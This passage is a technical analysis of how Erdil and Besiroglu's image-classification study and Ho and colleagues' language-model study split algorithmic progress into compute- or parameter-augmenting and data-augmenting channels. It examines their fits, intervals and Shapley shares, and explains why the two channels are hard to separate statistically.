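The Shapley value of a cause is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. In the example, the algorithms get (16 + 19)/2 = 17.5 points and the dataset gets (13.5 + 10.5)/2 = 12 points, which add up to the whole gain. With four causes (the two kinds of algorithmic progress, more compute and more data), there are 24 orders to average over.

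Erdil and Besiroglu applied the procedure to pairs of well-known models. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are convolutional networks from the mid-2010s, and ViT-e is the transformer from 2022. The remaining share in the AlexNet to ResNet50 row is what is left after subtracting both kinds of algorithmic progress.

| Pair | Compute-augmenting progress | Data-augmenting progress | More compute | More data |
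|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 59.7% | 5.2% | About 35% | No change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 36.0% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 24.2% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Compute-augmenting progress accounts for 92% of the algorithmic contribution between AlexNet and ResNet50, 87% between AlexNet and ViT-e, and 80% between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e. Epoch AI summarizes the results as showing that more than 75% of algorithmic progress is compute-augmenting. By its rough estimate, 45% of all progress in image classification came from more compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from more data.

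These shares look much more decisive than the growth rates, which differ by a factor of only 2.7. They come from the same six coefficients, however, so they are not independent evidence. Differentiating the model with respect to time shows where they come from. At any moment, the ratio of the compute-augmenting contribution to the data-augmenting one is

(r/s) × (1 − compute term)/(1 − data term)

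With the published trends, r/s is 8.4, so compute-augmenting progress contributes about eight times as much to accuracy when the two terms are equal. The ratio of the contributions is 11.5 between AlexNet and ResNet50, which implies that compute was the tighter limit. It is 4.0 between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e, which implies that data had become the tighter limit. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly suggest that compute-augmenting innovations may have become less important as budgets grew fast enough to reduce the need for them.

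They also repeated the decomposition on the log-odds scale, where going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The shares hardly changed. For AlexNet to ViT-e, they were 33.7% for compute-augmenting progress and 6.5% for data-augmenting progress. This check rules out one possible objection to the accounting, but it does not change the coefficients. However, the reported reductions in error do not add up. The table gives 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet50 and 13.8 from ResNet50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e.

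The shares also do not describe what would have happened if one cause had been absent. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader took the large share for algorithms to mean that a pause on the largest training runs would at most about double the time to advanced AI. Another objected that researchers find better algorithms by spending compute on experiments, so algorithmic progress would also stall if compute stopped growing. The first reader replied that those experiments are mostly small and could continue during such a pause. The decomposition cannot settle this argument because it takes each year's algorithms as given and does not model how researchers found them.

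### Whether progress was mostly compute-augmenting

The interval for effective compute lies entirely above zero, so the estimate is reasonable evidence that image-classification algorithms made better use of compute. It is much weaker evidence that they improved the use of compute more than the use of data, because the two intervals overlap from 25% to 134% and the interval for data extends well below zero.

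Two quantities can differ even when their intervals overlap. If the two estimates were independent and normally distributed, with standard errors that match the widths of their intervals, the probability that effective compute grew faster than effective data would be about 80%. This figure is rough, because neither assumption is accurate. Both time trends are fitted to the same improvement over the years, so a sample that gives a high value for one probably gives a low value for the other, which makes the difference between them less certain.

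Inconsistent labels on the intervals add to the doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu call the headline intervals 95% intervals, but write in an appendix that they report 90% intervals for all parameter estimates. If the 90% label is correct for the growth rates, 95% intervals would be about a fifth wider on a normal approximation.

Erdil and Besiroglu also had trouble getting a stable fit, which they blame on the size and quality of the dataset. The likelihood, which measures how well a set of coefficients explains the data, had several peaks of similar height. Depending on the version of the model, 2% to 5% of bootstrap samples ended up at a different peak from the usual one. The resulting distributions of estimates were skewed and had more than one peak, so standard errors describe them poorly.

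The most serious weakness of the comparison is that dataset size varies too little. Models trained on the standard 1.28 million images all have the same D, so comparing them with each other cannot help estimate b. The estimate of the data exponent depends on the minority of models with larger training sets, whose images also came from different sources. In the well-known pairs, the model trained on more data is also newer and used more compute. In the LessWrong discussion, the author accepted that the repeated use of one training set left the model "highly uncertain about the dataset side of things".

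To stabilize the fit, Erdil and Besiroglu used priors, which are assumptions about the coefficients that enter the calculation alongside the data. These priors shrink the coefficients toward zero, and Erdil and Besiroglu say the data parameters are poorly identified without them. A prior has the most influence where the data contain the least information, so the priors probably affected the data term more than the compute term. They could raise or lower the estimated growth of effective data, because shrinking s lowers the ratio s/b and shrinking b raises it. Their effect on the Shapley shares is easier to predict. At given values of the two terms, the data-augmenting contribution depends on s and not on b, so an s that is too small makes that contribution too small. The compute trend r may then rise to account for improvement that the data term no longer explains, so the priors could be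 responsible for some of the eightfold difference between r and s.

Measurement error may also have raised the estimate of compute-augmenting progress. Erdil and Besiroglu mention faster software for graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN library, as a kind of progress that their method captures. Where they estimated compute from training time, a faster library, like a faster kernel, makes training appear to use fewer FLOP than it did, and this false saving goes into the compute term. No similar error makes a dataset look smaller than it was.

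Some evidence favors the conclusion that progress was mostly compute-augmenting. If the data exponent stayed at 0.063 and effective data grew at 134% a year, the top of its interval, the data trend s would be 0.085. That is about half of the compute trend, so compute-augmenting progress would still contribute more to accuracy as long as the two errors were similar in size. Reversing the ranking requires a slower compute trend, a larger data exponent or a data error well above the compute error. All three are possible given the quality of the data. "Mostly compute-augmenting" is the best single guess from this dataset, but a modest change in the sample or the priors could overturn it.

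The estimate also simplifies by assuming a constant yearly rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate the efficiency of algorithms separately for each year, but they had too few models, most of them from later years. They warn against concluding that progress was steady. Gundlach and colleagues later raised a related problem for language models. The compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so gains that appear only at large scale can be mistaken for gains that come with time. The same mistake is possible for image models, whose compute also grew over the decade.

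### No replication, and continued use

No later study appears to have replicated the vision estimate, and no newer estimate for images seems to separate compute-augmenting from data-augmenting progress. The nearest recent work, *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026), compares several generations of small convolutional networks (CNNs). One of its experiments varies compute and data while keeping the architecture fixed, which is rare among the published results in the 2022 dataset, but the paper does not estimate a rate of progress.

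The network was EfficientNet-B0, and the tests used three small image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, training from scratch for 20 epochs gave an accuracy of 71.2%. Training from scratch for 100 epochs took about five times as long and gave 76.0%. A network already trained on ImageNet reached 86.1% after 20 epochs on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 57.4%, 60.5% and 78.1%. Additional images therefore helped far more than additional passes over the same images. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra images, because it omits the compute used for the earlier training and because Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet. The experiment shows how much a shortage of data can limit accuracy on a small dataset, but not whether newer algorithms have reduced that effect.

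Forecasters still use the nine-month figure. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites it as a more uncertain estimate than Hernandez and Brown's. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it with language estimates to study whether AI research could accelerate itself without more compute or more human researchers. In his simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

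Erdil and Besiroglu's own advice was more cautious. In the LessWrong discussion, one of them recommended against using such point estimates to forecast when AI will reach general human ability. Researchers can test an idea directly on ImageNet and see the result at once, which speeds up progress in a way that may not carry over to broader tasks. Some of the gains may also come from adapting to the benchmark. He pointed to experiments in which training networks to resist deliberately misleading images lowered their ImageNet accuracy but improved their performance on other classification tasks after further training. Methods tuned to ImageNet would count as algorithmic progress in the 2022 model even if they didn't improve classification of other images.

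## The language-model estimate, which favoured data

Two years after the vision paper, Ho and colleagues applied its method to language models and found the opposite. In their preferred fit, effective data grows about 3.5-fold a year and effective parameters do not grow. They posted a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version at NeurIPS later that year. Between the two versions, they rechecked their data and corrected errors, which changed some results enough to alter the split between parameters and data.

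### 231 models on three text benchmarks

The benchmarks are WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Both WikiText benchmarks come from Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Researchers report results on all three as perplexity, which is e^L for a loss of L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

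Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers. For 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and dataset size required for the fit. Slightly under half are transformers, and most of the rest are recurrent networks. They left out models that look up text while predicting, and models that developers had compressed or trained to imitate another model, because they expected these to scale differently. In the remaining sample, the number of tokens per parameter varies by more than five orders of magnitude, much more than in the ImageNet sample.

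Perplexity also depends on things other than N and D. Splitting words into smaller pieces lowered the perplexity of one older network by about 30% with no change to its architecture. Models that can use more of the preceding text also predict better, and Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly gain from longer contexts is 10% to 60% of the gain from algorithmic progress. The fit has no separate term for context length, so this gain ends up in one of the two trends, even though a longer context doesn't act like a larger model or dataset. Around 13% of the models had also trained on the test text.

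### Two error terms, each with its own trend

The fitted equation is the scaling law with a time trend in each term and without the irreducible loss E:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−r·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−s·t)

Here r is the yearly rate at which algorithmic progress shrinks the parameter term, and s is the rate for the data term. Ho and colleagues dropped E because they could not determine it from their data. A and B differ between benchmarks, but the exponents and trends are the same for all three.

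They arrived at this version by comparing 15 variants of the equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, for 90 combinations in total. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to every model except one, predicting the loss of the omitted model, repeating this for each model in turn and averaging the squared errors. A variant with too many coefficients tends to do badly on this test because it fits random noise in the sample.

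Ho and colleagues also tried an equation with training compute as its only input, and rejected it. It implies that a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens would do as well as a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Its estimates were also implausible, with effective compute doubling every one to five months.

### Coefficients and what they imply

The table gives the published coefficients with their 90% intervals. The last two rows follow from dividing each trend by its exponent.

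| | Parameter term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Time trend | −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) | 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |
| Scaling exponent | 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) | 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| Growth factor of the effective input per year | 0.99 | 3.5 |
| Doubling time of the effective input | None | 6.6 months |

The 3.5-fold growth in effective data comes from a modest trend and a very small exponent. For the smallest model and the smallest dataset in the sample, tested on WikiText-103, the fitted parameter term is about 2.47 and the data term about 2.21 at the reference date. A year of progress lowers the data term by 0.08 and hardly changes the parameter term. Doubling the dataset lowers the data term by only 2%, so getting the same improvement from more text would take about 3.5 times as much. Using about 1.5 times as many parameters would also give the same improvement.

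The exponent for parameters is about a quarter of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, and the exponent for data is about a ninth of theirs. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of compute in their sample explains the difference. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and within most of that range the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

They also considered whether leaving out E had lowered the exponents, but thought this unlikely because a fit with E gave nearly the same exponents. That fit put E at 0.00 for WikiText-103, 0.21 for Penn Treebank and −0.11 for WikiText-2. A negative irreducible loss is impossible, and a loss of zero would mean that an ideal predictor could predict every word of Wikipedia with certainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* put E at 1.69 or more for web text. The check therefore compared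 a fit without E to one in which E stayed close to zero, so it does not show how a realistic value would affect the exponents.

The compute equivalent of the transformer's 5.4% cut in reducible loss depends on the exponents used. With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, the cut is equivalent to using about 1.4 times the compute. Ho and colleagues, using exponents from their own sample, estimate 9.6 times the compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

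They write that neither time trend is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the fit gives no significant doubling time for effective parameters or for effective data. Only the combined doubling time for effective compute is significant. This is because the two trends are negatively correlated. Across repeated random samples of the models, a fit with a higher trend in one term tends to have a lower trend in the other. The sum of the trends was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 samples.

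For the data trend, this caution may be slightly too strong. The published 90% interval, 0.017 to 0.082, is clearly above zero. The sentence about significance was already in the preprint, where the 95% interval, −0.002 to 0.080, did include zero. In the published fit, the estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The fit gives fair evidence of some data-augmenting progress if the equation has the right form. It gives no evidence of parameter-augmenting progress, but the interval for that trend is wide. Its upper end, 0.017, would mean that effective parameters grow by 23% a year if the exponent is unchanged.

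### The missing column in the Shapley table

Ho and colleagues used the same Shapley procedure as the vision paper to break down the improvement from one well-known model to another. They attribute 48.1% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer to more parameters, 20.6% to more data and 32.1% to more efficient use of data. Data efficiency accounts for only 5.0% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 12.9% of the improvement from the transformer to Gopher, a much larger model from 2021. They conclude that scaling has contributed 60% to 95% of the gains and algorithms 5% to 40%.

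The published table omits parameter efficiency because the values were "almost always 0%". The preprint's table included it, with values from 0.6% to 4.9%. The three shares left in the published table add up to slightly more than 100% for nearly every pair, by as much as 1.1 points between the 2012 network and a 2016 one. Rounding to one decimal place cannot produce a gap that large, so the omitted share was probably slightly negative, as a trend of −0.001 would imply.

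The near-zero shares are not separate evidence that parameter efficiency stayed constant. Ho and colleagues calculated them from the central estimates alone and describe them as illustrative. Because the central estimate of the parameter trend is −0.001, the calculation gives a share close to zero for any pair of models, however uncertain that estimate is.

### Doubling times for effective compute

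The preferred fit gives a median doubling time for effective compute of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. To allow for uncertainty about the equation, Ho and colleagues also pooled the estimates from its variants, which gave a median of 7.5 months and an interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. They label this interval 95% in one place and 90% in others, but 90% must be correct, since a footnote gives the 95% interval as 0.9 to 24.6 months. They are sceptical of the very fast rates at the lower end.

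The preprint by Ho and colleagues gave a median of 8.4 months for the preferred fit and 7.8 months for the pooled estimate. Its headline interval was 5 to 14 months, compared with about 2 to 22 in the published version, and Epoch AI's summary gives the narrower range. The interval widened partly because the preprint pooled the ten best combinations of variant and penalty, several of which could share one equation, whereas the published version takes each variant once. The revision also lowered the estimated saving from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The saving was a factor of two to four in the preprint, and in the published version it is 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM (540 billion parameters).

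Ho and colleagues got the same 6.1 months with a second method. They calculated how much the loss falls when a developer doubles the compute budget and splits it optimally between parameters and data, then how long algorithmic progress takes to produce the same fall. This supports the estimate of total progress but cannot test how that progress is divided between effective parameters and effective data, because when compute is split optimally, the loss depends only on their product.

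A more direct comparison gave a slower rate of progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of an earlier one and compared their training compute. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and that needed to match ALiBi, a later transformer, halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times lie outside the 90% interval of the preferred fit but inside the pooled one. Ho and colleagues do not rely on this method because it uses few models and the result depends on which reference model is chosen.

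Over nine years, the pooled rate compounds to about a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving, and that many innovations help only at certain scales. The growth implied for data alone is even harder to believe. At 3.5-fold a year, effective data grows about 90,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Taken literally, this growth means a 2023 algorithm could learn as much from 1,100 tokens as a 2014 algorithm learned from 100 million.

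### The split under other specifications

Ho and colleagues refitted the equation under several other assumptions, mainly to see whether the doubling time for effective compute would change. Their appendices give the coefficients of each fit, which are enough to calculate the split. Each pair of numbers in the table is a time trend and its scaling exponent. The growth factors follow from dividing the trend by the exponent, and the last column gives the published medians.

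| Specification | Parameters: trend, exponent | Data: trend, exponent | Effective parameters per year | Effective data per year | Effective compute doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | −0.001, 0.083 | 0.038, 0.030 | × 0.99 | × 3.5 | 6.1 months |
| With irreducible loss | −0.005, 0.085 | 0.044, 0.028 | × 0.94 | × 4.8 | 5.4 months |
| Data measured as tokens seen | −0.090, 0.168 | 0.070, 0.018 | × 0.59 | × 49 | 3.0 months |
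| Tokens seen, with diminishing returns to repeats | −0.020, 0.090 | 0.071, 0.026 | × 0.80 | × 15 | 3.4 months |
| Clustered errors | −0.052, 0.120 | 0.060, 0.020 | × 0.65 | × 20 | 4.5 months |
| Separate term for the transformer | −0.048, 0.117 | 0.052, 0.018 | × 0.66 | × 18 | Not given |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text, not its test text | 0.009, 0.052 | 0.043, 0.037 | × 1.19 | × 3.2 | 5.7 months |

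The clustered-errors fit uses all the models from each paper instead of at most three, and estimates the correlation between the errors of models from the same paper, which was about 0.45. The transformer fit includes a constant percentage reduction in loss for every transformer, which accounts for part of the improvement that would otherwise be attributed to the time trends.

In every row, effective data grows faster than effective parameters. In all seven fits, the 90% interval for the data trend lies above zero, while the interval for the parameter trend includes zero. This is the best statistical support for the view that progress was data-augmenting. However, it is weaker than seven independent results would be, because the fits use largely the same models and nearly the same equation.

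The sizes of the estimates are also hard to accept. In six of the seven fits, effective parameters shrink, in three of them by more than 30% a year. That would mean researchers kept finding algorithms that made worse use of a model's size. In the tokens-seen fit, effective parameters would fall by a factor of about 200 over a decade while effective data rose 49-fold every year. Nobody has proposed a mechanism for such a pattern. A more natural explanation is that the fit split one improvement between two trends, overestimating the growth in effective data and offsetting the error with a decline in effective parameters.

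Of the seven fits, only the one limited to models that had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text has a positive parameter trend, with an interval from −0.009 to 0.016. In that fit, parameter-augmenting progress makes up 13% of the growth in effective compute. It excludes about 15% of the sample, including the models that had trained on the test text, so it is arguably the cleanest fit.

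The clustered-errors fit changed most between versions. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated a parameter trend of 0.026 and a data trend of 0.016, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.031. These estimates imply that effective parameters grew 1.4-fold a year and effective data 1.7-fold, with parameter-augmenting progress making up about 40% of the total. With the same method in the published version, effective parameters shrink by a third each year. The new estimate of the parameter trend, −0.052, is within the preprint's 95% interval of −0.160 to 0.034, so it does not contradict the old one. But correcting some entries in the dataset shifted the result from a fairly even split to a completely one-sided one, so the fit is weak evidence about which resource algorithms have saved.

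### Progress in only one of the two terms

A more direct test is to remove one of the trends and see whether the predictions get worse. Four of Ho and colleagues' 15 models do this. Models 2 and 8 allow progress only in the data term, and models 3 and 9 only in the parameter term. Models 8 and 9 have separate constants for each benchmark, like the preferred model (model 7), while models 2 and 3 use the same constants for all three benchmarks. The table gives each variant's lowest cross-validation error across the six penalty strengths.

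| Form of progress | Model | Published error | Preprint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 0.0629 | 0.0631 |
| Both terms (preferred) | 7 | 0.0468 | 0.0486 |
| Data term only | 8 | 0.0467 | 0.0487 |
| Parameter term only | 9 | 0.0461 | 0.0493 |
| Both terms, shared constants | 1 | 0.0476 | 0.0523 |
| Data term only, shared constants | 2 | 0.0505 | 0.0537 |
| Parameter term only, shared constants | 3 | 0.0473 | 0.0522 |
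| Same percentage cut in both terms | 12 | 0.0457 | 0.0490 |
| Both terms, separate exponents for transformers | 13 | 0.0438 | 0.0501 |
| Changing exponents only | 14 | 0.0514 | 0.0630 |
| Both terms and changing exponents | 15 | 0.0461 | 0.0486 |

With separate constants for each benchmark, adding a time trend to either term reduces the error by about a quarter. The choice of term makes little difference. In the published chart, which ranks the variants by cross-validation performance, the parameter-only model 9 comes directly behind the preferred model, and the data-only model 8 is three places further back. By the published errors, however, model 9 is slightly better than both. Parameter-only progress predicted better than data-only progress in 11 of the 12 combinations of six penalty strengths and two treatments of the constants.

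This result counts against reading the preferred fit as evidence that progress was purely data-augmenting. If the sample contained strong evidence for that, a fit that allowed progress only in the parameter term would predict noticeably worse, but it predicts at least as well. The result does not show that progress was parameter-augmenting, because the errors of models 7, 8 and 9 differ by less than 2%, and changing the penalty on model 7 alone moves its error by more than that. In the preprint, model 8 ranked ahead of model 9. The parameter trend of −0.001 is from one of several ways to fit these data, and another has a data trend of exactly zero.

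Cross-validation is an imperfect test here because up to two other models from the same paper as the omitted one can remain in the sample, with similar algorithms and inputs. Any reasonable equation can then predict the omitted model's loss fairly easily. A harder test would leave out whole papers, or all the models with unusually many tokens per parameter, for which the two kinds of progress imply different losses. Ho and colleagues do not report such a test.

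Model 12 cuts both terms by the same percentage each year, and its published error is also lower than the preferred model's. Ho and colleagues call it "Hicks-neutral", but the name fits only if the two exponents are equal. With exponents of 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data, equal cuts make effective data grow 2.8 times as fast as effective parameters. About 73% of the growth in effective compute would then count as data-augmenting. Some of data's apparent dominance in this sample therefore comes from its small exponent, not from faster improvement in the data term.

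Ho and colleagues say they chose model 7 because it is simpler and gives a single rate of progress, although model 10, which has separate trends for each benchmark, predicted best. The two were nearly equal in the preprint, with errors of 0.0486 for model 7 and 0.0485 for model 10. In the published version, model 10 has an error of 0.0422, and ten of the 14 other variants have a lower error than model 7. The paper doesn't include coefficients for most of these variants, so their splits between parameters and data are unknown.

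### Progress through changing exponents

Gains that grow with scale would change the exponents, which the preferred model keeps fixed. Model 14 allows progress only through exponents that change over time, and model 15 adds the usual two trends.

Ho and colleagues conclude that changing exponents contributed negligibly to progress. They report that model 14 predicts about as well as a model with no progress, that its exponents hardly change, and that the ordinary trends account for most of the progress in model 15. The published errors only partly support the claim about model 14's predictions. With any penalty, its error is about 0.064, as high as with no progress. Without a penalty, the error is 0.0514, which is clearly better than no progress but worse than the preferred model.

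The way the equation is written may explain the difference. In both models, each exponent equals a constant plus a rate multiplied by log Y, where Y is the year. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The rates that Ho and colleagues report, around 0.001 to 0.01, would then leave the exponents practically constant. A noticeable change would require a rate at least a hundred times larger, which the penalty discourages. If so, models 14 and 15 could hardly have detected changing exponents unless the penalty was zero. The preprint's results fit this explanation less well, because model 14 did badly there even without a penalty.

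Model 13 avoids the problem because it gives transformers different exponents from other networks. Its published error of 0.0438 is about 6% below the preferred model's and the second lowest of the 15 variants. The paper states that the preferred model outperforms models 13 to 15, which was true of the preprint's errors, but in the published table it outperforms only model 14. The scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues also gave different exponents for transformers and for LSTMs, the main type of recurrent network in the sample. If the move to transformers changed the exponents, the resulting gain would have to appear in an equation with fixed exponents as a trend over time, in the parameter term or the data term.

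## Why the two channels are hard to separate

The fits for language models give roughly similar estimates of how much the loss fell each year, but very different estimates of how much of that fall came from better use of parameters and how much from better use of data. The algebra of the scaling law explains most of this difference and shows which experiments could resolve it.

### Two trends with one measurable sum

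In the random resamples by Ho and colleagues, either the parameter trend r or the data trend s could come out negative, but their sum was positive in 94.9% of cases. If the two estimates, which have standard errors of 0.021 and 0.022, were independent and normally distributed, that share would be only about 89%, so their correlation is roughly −0.45. The sample is therefore more informative about total progress than about how it divides between the two channels, because with this correlation the sum (0.037) is 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the difference (0.039) is only 1.1.

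Ho and colleagues write that the doubling time for effective compute is always positive because the trends offset each other, but a positive sum of r and s does not guarantee this. With the fitted exponents, if r were 0.05 and s were −0.03, effective parameters would grow at 60% a year and effective data would shrink at 100% a year, so effective compute would fall.

The correlation follows from the small exponents. When x is small, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x. Applying this to both terms of the fitted equation, with N and D measured relative to the smallest model and dataset in the sample, gives

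L ≈ (A + B) − α·A·ln N − β·B·ln D − (A·r + B·s)·t

Time now appears only once, multiplied by a weighted sum of the two trends. The equation has six unknowns (A, B, α, β, r and s) but only four coefficients, so many combinations of the six fit equally well. An irreducible loss E would add to A + B, which helps explain why Ho and colleagues could not determine E.

Their published fits largely match this approximation. The table below is calculated from their coefficients and does not appear in their paper. It shows the terms for the smallest model and dataset on WikiText-103, and how much each trend lowers the loss per year.

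| Fit | A | B | A + B | Yearly fall from r | Yearly fall from s | Total yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2.47 | 2.21 | 4.67 | −0.002 | 0.084 | 0.081 |
| With irreducible loss | 2.30 | 2.42 | 4.72 | −0.012 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Tokens seen | 1.24 | 3.67 | 4.91 | −0.112 | 0.257 | 0.145 |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | 2.49 | 2.18 | 4.67 | −0.050 | 0.155 | 0.105 |
| Clustered errors | 1.43 | 3.28 | 4.71 | −0.074 | 0.197 | 0.123 |
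| Separate term for the transformer | 1.43 | 3.27 | 4.70 | −0.069 | 0.170 | 0.101 |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text | 3.08 | 1.42 | 4.50 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 0.089 |

A and B each vary by a factor of about 2.5, but their sum stays between 4.5 and 4.9. The data trend's contribution varies more than fourfold and the parameter trend's contribution changes sign, while the total varies by less than a factor of two. Even the total can't be estimated precisely without most of the sample. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the 127 models that are not transformers, the 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative doubling time would mean that algorithms got worse.

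The information about the split comes from the approximation's errors. Suppose the smallest model's loss falls by 0.08 a year. The loss of a model with 10,000 times as many parameters and tokens then falls by 0.061 a year if all progress is in the data term, but by only 0.037 if it is all in the parameter term, because the parameter term shrinks faster as models grow. A researcher would have to detect this gap of about 0.02 a year among models whose individual losses differ from the preferred fit's predictions by about 0.22.

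Averaging over many models does not solve the problem, because large and small models were not spread evenly over the years. Ho and colleagues list the joint arrival of scaling and better algorithms among their limitations. If the typical model grows steadily, a larger exponent α and a larger trend r have nearly the same effect on the parameter term over time. The seven published fits show this trade-off, with the parameter trend falling steadily from 0.009 to −0.090 as the parameter exponent rises from 0.052 to 0.168. The slope is about what 2.5-fold annual growth in the typical model's size would produce. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fits differ in their samples and definitions.

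### Elasticities close to one

The elasticity of substitution, calculated from the fitted exponents as σ = 2/(2 + α + β), is 0.95 for the preferred language fit. For the vision fit, whose inputs are compute and images, it is 0.90 at the point where 1% more of either input has the same effect. The vision formula before its additive approximation gives a value slightly closer to 1. Both the language and vision values are close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, at which no data on inputs and output can separate the two kinds of progress.

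Controlled experiments give lower values. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports scaling laws from over 500 models trained under uniform conditions. On unfiltered text, the exponents for validation loss were 0.30 for parameters and 0.33 for tokens, which implies an elasticity of 0.76. Hoffmann and colleagues' refitted law implied 0.74.

In Kmenta's approximation, the terms that distinguish the channels are proportional to (1 − σ)/(2σ), which equals (α + β)/4 here. This factor is 0.03 for the language fit, 0.05 for the vision fit and 0.16 for the experiments, so the signal is more than five times as strong with the experimental exponents as with the language fit's. If the experimental exponents are closer to the truth, parameters and data are less interchangeable than the language fit implies. Noise and the missing irreducible loss could then have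 made the two channels look more alike than they are, and better data could separate them.

### When the split changes the doubling time

For a developer who divides compute optimally, the split between channels has no effect on the measured rate of progress. At the optimum, the two error terms satisfy

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

a balance condition that also appears in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026). Write P for the parameter term and Q for the data term, so that αP = βQ. Algorithmic progress lowers the loss at the rate rP + sQ. Growth in compute of 1%, divided optimally, lowers it by 1% of αP. Dividing the first by the second gives the equivalent growth in compute:

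(rP + sQ)/(αP) = r/α + s/β = g_N + g_D

A given fall in loss therefore fixes g_N + g_D, whichever term it came from.

The models in the sample were not generally at this optimum. With the fitted exponents, the data term would be 2.8 times as large as the parameter term at the optimum. For the smallest model and dataset, it is slightly smaller than the parameter term, and when both inputs are 10,000 times greater, it is only about 1.5 times as large. When the terms are equal, the fall in loss determines r + s instead, and the rate of growth in effective compute depends on which exponent divides each trend. The next table holds the sum of the trends at 0.037 and keeps the fitted exponents. The table is an illustrative calculation, not a result from Ho and colleagues.

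| Share of the summed trend in the data term | Growth rate of effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 123% | 6.7 months |
| 75% | 104% | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 84% | 9.9 months |
| 25% | 64% | 12.9 months |
| 0% | 45% | 18.7 months |

The doubling time is about 7 months if all progress is in data and about 19 months if all of it is in parameters. This is because doubling the data lowers the data term by only 2%, while doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by 6%, so the same fall in loss takes more doublings of data than of parameters.

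A refit would probably give a doubling time shorter than 19 months, because the exponent would change along with the trend. If the exponent changed as it does across the seven published fits, an all-parameter version would have one of about 0.04 and a doubling time of nine or ten months. The uncertain split is therefore part of the reason the headline figure for language is uncertain, but it perhaps accounts for a factor of 1.5 rather than 3.

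In vision, the headline figure counts only the compute channel, so it depends more directly on how progress is split between the two channels. Suppose the compute and data errors are equal and the two trends still sum to the fitted value of 0.178. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy then halves every 7.2 months under any split. But effective compute would double every 7.2 months if all progress were in the compute term and every 14.4 months if half were. It would not grow if all progress were in the data term.

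### Why images and text gave opposite answers

The disagreement could be due to chance. Using rough normal approximations, there is about an 80% chance that effective compute grew faster than effective data in vision, and about an 86% chance that the data trend exceeds the parameter trend in language. Several differences between the studies could also have contributed.

The choice of inputs matters mainly when developers train on the same data many times. For single-epoch runs, replacing N with C/(6D) in the language equation leaves both time trends in their original terms, so measuring compute instead of parameters would not reverse the language result. With several epochs, an optimizer that needs fewer passes counts as compute-augmenting progress in the vision equation but not as progress in the language equation, because N, D and the loss are unchanged. Some of the compute-augmenting progress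 in vision may therefore be of a kind the language equation omits. Refitting the language data with compute and dataset size as inputs would show how much this matters, but no one appears to have done this.

Text corpora also changed over the period, while most image models trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. Better text counts as data-augmenting progress in language, and the choice of corpus can greatly affect these benchmarks. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, without increasing the total amount of text, cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so this change of corpus was equivalent to nearly four years of progress.

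This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues consider the direction of the effect ambiguous. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which resembles the test text more closely than a web corpus does. The move to web text could therefore have made later models look less data-efficient, especially models like GPT-2 that trained without Wikipedia.

The definition of data is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two teams' results. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that the data variable in a fitted curve may record unique examples, processed tokens or epochs, and that its meaning has to match what the experimenters varied. But both teams used dataset size in their main estimates. When Ho and colleagues switched to tokens seen, the estimated data trend rose from 0.038 to 0.070, further from the vision result.

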